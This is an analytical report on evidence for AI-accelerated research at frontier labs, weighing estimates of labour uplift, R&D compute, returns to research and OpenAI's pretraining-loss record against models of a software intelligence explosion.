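labour uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work once they have enough code. AI would then have to make coding 23 times faster for them to write eight times as much code, and the time saved would still give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to make coding only 4.2 times faster, and the uplift is 3.1.

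Kwa lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 to allow for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code. The estimate could be lower still if AI writes longer programs for the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers with AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, and correcting for that would lower the estimate to about 2. On the other hand, if AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the original 2.8 rises to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

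This is hard to reconcile with an uplift of 10. To reach 10 with eight times as much code, researchers would also have to do the other half of their work, such as reading, planning and meetings, 12.5 times faster. If AI didn't help with that half, they would need to write 100 times as much code as before. Kwa's data end in June, and code output was growing quickly. It had risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. But even if it had doubled again by October, the formula would give an uplift of only 4.

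### Tadepalli's case for crediting R&D compute

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026), Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that this doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute.

The argument uses Greenblatt's exponents. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and R&D compute stays the same, software progress becomes K^0.55 times as fast. Each additional GPU-hour also becomes K^0.55 times as valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. If chips cost no more than before, the company should keep adding them until an extra GPU-hour is worth only what it used to be. That happens when R&D compute has also grown K-fold:

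speed-up = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Based on the exponents, labour accounts for 55 percent of this speed-up and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, with the other 20 percent unexplained.

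The post quotes several employees METR interviewed. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said Claude let them try many more experiments at once. A third was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks suggest that staff used much of their extra labour to launch more experiments, which requires more chips. But they come from a few people at one company and don't show how much its compute grew.

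Tadepalli's result depends on the assumption that extra compute costs no more per chip than the compute Anthropic already has, which is probably false. The company has to find new suppliers or take chips away from training and from paying customers. Suppose the cost of an extra GPU-hour rises by a factor of m each time R&D compute doubles. The best increase in compute is then smaller, and AI's share of the joint gain from labour and compute becomes

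AI's share = (0.55 + e) ÷ (1 + e), where e = log₂ m

At constant cost, e is zero and AI's share is 55 percent. The share is 72 percent if the cost rises by half with each doubling, and 78 percent if it rises twofold. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If labour and compute replace each other less easily than in Greenblatt's formula, the share stays below 75 percent even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

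Rental prices rose by much less than that: a GPU-hour was about 30 percent more expensive by May 2026. But a chip can cost a company more than its rental price if the company has too few of them. When Anthropic moves a chip from customers to research, it also loses the revenue from those customers, and it paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic's true cost curve is therefore probably steeper than rental prices suggest, though a 2.5-fold rise per doubling seems high.

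Anthropic might also have been slow to add R&D compute. This would bring AI's share back to 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible, since AI companies constantly reconsider how to divide their chips. In August, OpenAI moved most of the GPUs freed by its Astra restrictions to other models within a week, which supports this view. However, moving chips between research projects is easier than increasing the total for research.

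The size of the increase is harder to explain this way. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, Anthropic would need about 2.5 times as much R&D compute as it would have had at its earlier growth rate. If compute would otherwise have tripled in a year, as Kwa assumes, it would have had to grow more than sevenfold. Moving chips from customers to research could supply only part of that. If research already had half the chips, taking all the others would only double its share. Anthropic would have to get the rest by buying chips faster than before.

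AI's share of the total acceleration also depends on the exponents. It would fall from 44 percent to about 27 percent if labour had a weight of one third, as the spending estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite would imply.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be counting different things. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, then AI caused the gains from both the extra labour and the extra chips, which would justify METR's 80 percent. But if a government had capped Anthropic's R&D compute and left its AI tools alone, the company would have lost the gain from the extra chips, so Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging how much a shortage of compute would slow the loop.

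### Which readings fit a compute limit

The three estimates of labour uplift look less contradictory after accounting for different growth in R&D compute. The table gives the labour uplift that each possible speed-up requires if labour and compute have equal weights. Like Cotra's first step, it assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate and that software efficiency used to grow one to two times as fast as training compute. It does not correct for ideas getting harder to find.

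| Capability growth, relative to the old rate | Software progress | Labour uplift if R&D compute keeps its old growth rate | Labour uplift if R&D compute rises in step with labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 | 2.5–3 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 | 4–5 |

Kwa's estimate of an uplift of about 2.5 fits a doubling of capability growth if Anthropic also gave its researchers far more compute than the earlier trend. It also fits with no compute above that trend if the true speed-up is only about 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes other developers' models. An uplift of 10 would fit if capability growth doubled and R&D compute stayed on trend. The consequences of a chip shortage for a company would differ greatly between these cases.

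The last of them would be evidence against a tight compute limit. In the CES formula, a negative ρ caps what extra labour can achieve with a given stock of compute. These are the labour uplifts needed for faster software progress, assuming equal weights and no extra compute.

| ρ | Ceiling on the speed-up | Uplift for 2 times the pace | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
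| 0 | none | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| −1 | 2 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

Software progress at 2.5 times the old pace without extra compute would rule out a ceiling of 2. It would also make a ceiling of 4 doubtful, because that would require a 14-fold gain in labor productivity, and even the staff's own reports put the gain at about 12-fold. It would hardly help distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling at all. Even with no ceiling, compute would still matter a great deal. With equal weights and ρ at zero, doubling R&D compute would speed up software progress by another 41 percent.

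If R&D compute grew as fast as labour, the measured speed-up is no evidence of where compute sets a ceiling. When both inputs grow by the same factor, the CES formula gives that factor as the speed-up for every value of ρ. The past year's speed-up would therefore be the same whether labour could replace compute easily or not at all, and the difference would appear only when Anthropic could no longer add chips as fast as it added labour. METR's finding that there is no clear compute bottleneck over the next 12 months would hold only while the company could keep buying chips at that pace.

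A true speed-up of 1.4 would be consistent with even the lowest ceiling in the table. With a ρ of −1, software progress at 1.6 to 1.8 times the old pace requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, which is more than Kwa estimates but less than staff themselves report.

The public cannot see how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew before and after October 2025. METR may know much of the answer because, according to Mowshowitz, it saw data on training compute for each kind of training. Outsiders would also need to know how much of the R&D compute runs agents and how much runs experiments. Globaia reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If each used $29 of tokens an hour, as the Athanor agents did, they would use about $7.6 billion of tokens a year at list prices. Anthropic's agents may use far more or far less than that, but at this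 scale inference could compete with experiments for a substantial share of the company's chips.

Anthropic evidently has some of these figures. In September, it reported that 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July went to safety, as did 12 percent of the compute used by AI systems doing research, so it must count those systems' compute separately. METR had planned its own check of how the company divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

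## How fast the loop could tighten

Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether it will keep rising. Better software lets the same chips run more agents or more capable ones, which adds research labour that improves the software further. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. The loop speeds up only if the effect of the added labour is stronger than the effect of the added difficulty.

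### The returns parameter

Economists compare the two effects with a returns parameter, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the efficiency of their software has just doubled in 12 months. Three steps give the time to the next doubling:

1. The same chips can now run twice as many agents, so research labour doubles.
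2. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one.
3. Twice the labour does this work, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

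Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r at 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 41 months. No technology can improve without limit, so forecasters have to add an end point.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a more general formula:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p, which is at most 1, accounts for agents duplicating each other's work and for the limited value of extra labour when experiment compute is fixed. If r is 2, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before when p is 0.5, compared with 71 percent when p is 1. A lower p makes the pace change more slowly, but r alone determines whether the pace rises or falls.

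A fixed stock of experiment compute also lowers r. If labour and experiments have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, holding experiments constant halves r. A field with an r of 2 when both inputs grow together would then have an r of 1, just enough to keep progress from slowing.

Forethought estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. One of its sources found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort had doubled once a year over that period, r would be 1.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.4. Uncertainty about the halving time alone therefore leaves open whether r is above or below one.

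Such estimates may also be too high if much of the gain came from algorithms that help only as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for their runs to grow much. That argument is weaker for a public estimate that spans eleven years.

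### Forethought's simulation

The simulation starts when agents take over all the research at an AI company. This is the scenario Forethought used in its 2024 interviews, with 900 times the labour. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed, labour grows in proportion to software, and nobody pauses to check whether new models are safe. Labour and compute combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, so scarce compute slows progress but doesn't cap it.

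Forethought ran this model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In these runs, software progress starts out 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The returns parameter ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The median starting speed-up is lower than some of the estimates behind it. When interviewers asked researchers directly how much faster AI progress would be, the average answer was 5 times. Forethought converts this to 10 times for software alone because it assumes that software supplies half of all progress. Another group of researchers thought they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a speed-up of 21 times under some further assumptions.

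In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years' worth did. The chance of fitting that progress into four months was about 40 percent for at least three years' worth and about 10 percent for at least ten.

The starting speed-up matters at least as much to these results as the feedback does. Three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress, because software has to replace the contribution of new chips. A constant speed-up of 6 would be enough, and 60 percent of the assumed distribution of starting speed-ups lies above 6. Runs that accelerate and runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out. If scarce experiments capped software progress at 6 times its old pace, as the estimate from US manufacturing implied, overall progress could reach at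 most three years in one.

The loop would end at the limit of software efficiency, which Forethought estimates is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first fully automated system. About four of these would make training as efficient as human learning, if the first system took 10^28 operations to train. The rest would have to come from better data and better learning algorithms than people have, and Forethought says its estimate of that part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

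In the simulation, r falls steadily from its starting value, r₀, to zero as software approaches the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, after a share 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings. That share is about 17 percent for the median starting value of 1.2 and about 72 percent for 3.6.

Forethought tells readers not to trust the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as now and might be 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. The simulation does not predict when this faster progress would start. METR's *Notes* list a simple model by Kwa from February 2026 that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, but the model predates METR's finding of the speed-up at Anthropic.

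### Acceleration that sustains itself

Full automation does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because improvements could get harder faster than the agents get better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separately define a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In a July 2026 summary for METR, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say they want to know whether forecasters should expect capabilities to accelerate.

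Their condition depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity grows when another grows by 1 percent. In a single loop, one can multiply the elasticities of all the stages. Suppose 1 percent better software yields 1 percent more labour, 1 percent more labour yields 0.5 percent more research effort, and 1 percent more effort lets software get 2.4 percent better before progress falls back to its old rate. The product is 1.2, which is Forethought's median r. If scarce compute reduced the 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent, the product would fall to 0.96 and the acceleration would die out.

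Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses similar stages to interpret Anthropic's speed-up. Research labour seems to have grown a lot while the models gained about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, so Davidson now thinks better models add much more labour than expected. The compute multiplier in TasteVal has recently doubled about every three months, which supports the same conclusion.

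Davidson is much less sure about the step from labour to research effort. The speed-up is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not against a ceiling on progress at several times today's pace. Davidson now finds an explosion more likely but thinks it "could still go either way". Outsiders cannot rule out faster growth in experiment compute, which would weaken even this update.

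*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above one and fade when it is below one. The number can pass one before anyone notices an acceleration. For example, with an r of 1.2, each doubling takes at most 11 percent less time than the one before, which would be hard to see in noisy benchmark scores. Progress can be very fast even with the number below one if a company keeps adding chips and people.

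### Training time as a floor

Forethought's simulation uses an assumed recent software doubling time of three months, which falls to 11 days at the median starting speed-up. Training a new frontier model can take three months or more, long enough for eight doublings at the faster rate. Some improvements don't have to wait for training. A more efficient way of running an existing model, or a better tool for agents to use, lets a company run more agents the same day. But a better training method adds no research labour until somebody has trained a model with it.

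In an invented example, a company needs six months of research and three months of training for its next generation of models. Each generation halves the research time for the one after it.

| Generation | Research | Research and training, if training always takes 3 months | Research and training, if training time also halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
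| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Total for five | 11.6 | 26.6 | 17.4 |

If training always takes three months, the company can never produce more than four generations a year, three times its original rate. Progress could speed up by more than that only if each generation brought a larger improvement. If training time also halves with each generation, any number of generations fits into 18 months.

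Shortening training, however, leaves less of each efficiency gain for improving the model. Suppose each generation's algorithms are four times as efficient as the last. If training stays at three months, the company can use the whole factor of four to make the model more capable. If it instead halves the training time with each generation on the same chips, only a factor of two is left, so each generation improves by one doubling instead of two. A company that did this would trail one that kept training at three months for almost 17 months before overtaking it. Even this assumes that the smaller improvements still halve the research time.

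Forethought responds to the objection about training time by proposing that a company use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run. It also ran a version of its simulation in which part of the software progress goes into faster training, and its broad conclusion held. So far, though, companies have mostly preferred smarter models to shorter runs, and the training steps in a shorter run would still have to happen one after another.

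Faster research alone would do little to shorten the current gap between model generations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from public information that OpenAI's models code-named Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months apart, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If these figures are right and research and training don't overlap, instant research would make new generations arrive only 1.25 to 2 times as often.

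Safety testing could add to the minimum time each generation takes. If the company in the example spent a month testing each generation before using it, its maximum would fall from four generations a year to three. AISI considers the future speed of AI research uncertain and sees reasons it could slow down or speed up. It warns that a speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

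### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most striking public sign of acceleration since METR's assessment is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November to help AI companies agree on shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way to express this loss.

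*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is high partly because the earlier period was slow, so it does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but almost entirely through post-training and reasoning.

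gw offers an explanation that needs no help from agents. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all those ideas together and use the chips it had accumulated. On this reading, the fast decline should end when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation to beat.

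Better training data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about nine hours on one H100, so the split may differ at OpenAI's scale. Agents can help select and generate data, but a company can also buy it.

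The measurement also relies on a small test sample, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make older and newer scores hard to compare. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Pretraining loss also does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, estimates how much this leaves out. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35 to 75 percent). It is unclear whether the same holds for OpenAI's models.

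Broader capability scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR researchers tentatively attribute this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If so, a model that predicts text much better would not necessarily gain as much from thinking for longer.

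OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining has improved unusually fast in 2026. To tell how much agents contributed, outsiders would need to know how much compute and what data went into each model, and when researchers had the ideas behind it.

### Naam's sceptical case and Cotra's extrapolation

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 is enough for that, today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Each gain then produces a second gain a tenth to a fifth as large, which produces a third that is smaller again. Added together, at a strength of 0.2,

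1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

so feedback would add 25 percent to the original gain, or 11 percent at a strength of 0.1. Forethought's median r of 1.2 is 6 to 12 times as high as Naam's estimate, if both numbers measure the same thing.

Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. If so, better AI may be needed to prevent a slowdown. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

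Another part of the case was that nobody had seen a runaway acceleration. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record, which both came out later, make it harder to argue that progress isn't accelerating at all. They weaken the argument about resources less, because AI companies kept adding chips throughout the year.

Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find, but reaches a very different conclusion. If Anthropic's present pace can only be explained by AI multiplying its researchers' work by about ten, AI is already a large part of the research effort. Better models should then speed up researchers further, which would lead to better models sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this process gives superintelligence within a year, much earlier than most outside researchers have forecast.

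A simplified calculation shows why compounding gives such early dates. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time models gain two years' worth of progress, measured at the original pace. Once the pace has doubled, the next such gain takes 12 months, and the ones after it take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so an unlimited number fit into two years. If the pace instead doubled after every one year's worth of progress, the whole series would fit into one year. But if training prevents two years' worth of progress from ever taking less than three months, the pace levels off at 8 times the original.

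The weak point of the extrapolation is that the public data don't yet show any compounding. Two straight lines, the second about twice as steep as the first, fit Anthropic's scores reasonably well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. That change coincided with the first reasoning models, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

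Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. A new method can therefore double the pace once without starting a feedback loop.

Cotra's argument could hold even if the acceleration isn't visible yet, because AI's contribution would have had to grow during the year just to maintain the faster pace. But if progress is compounding, Anthropic's scores should soon start to rise more steeply again, without a new training method or a jump in compute to explain it.
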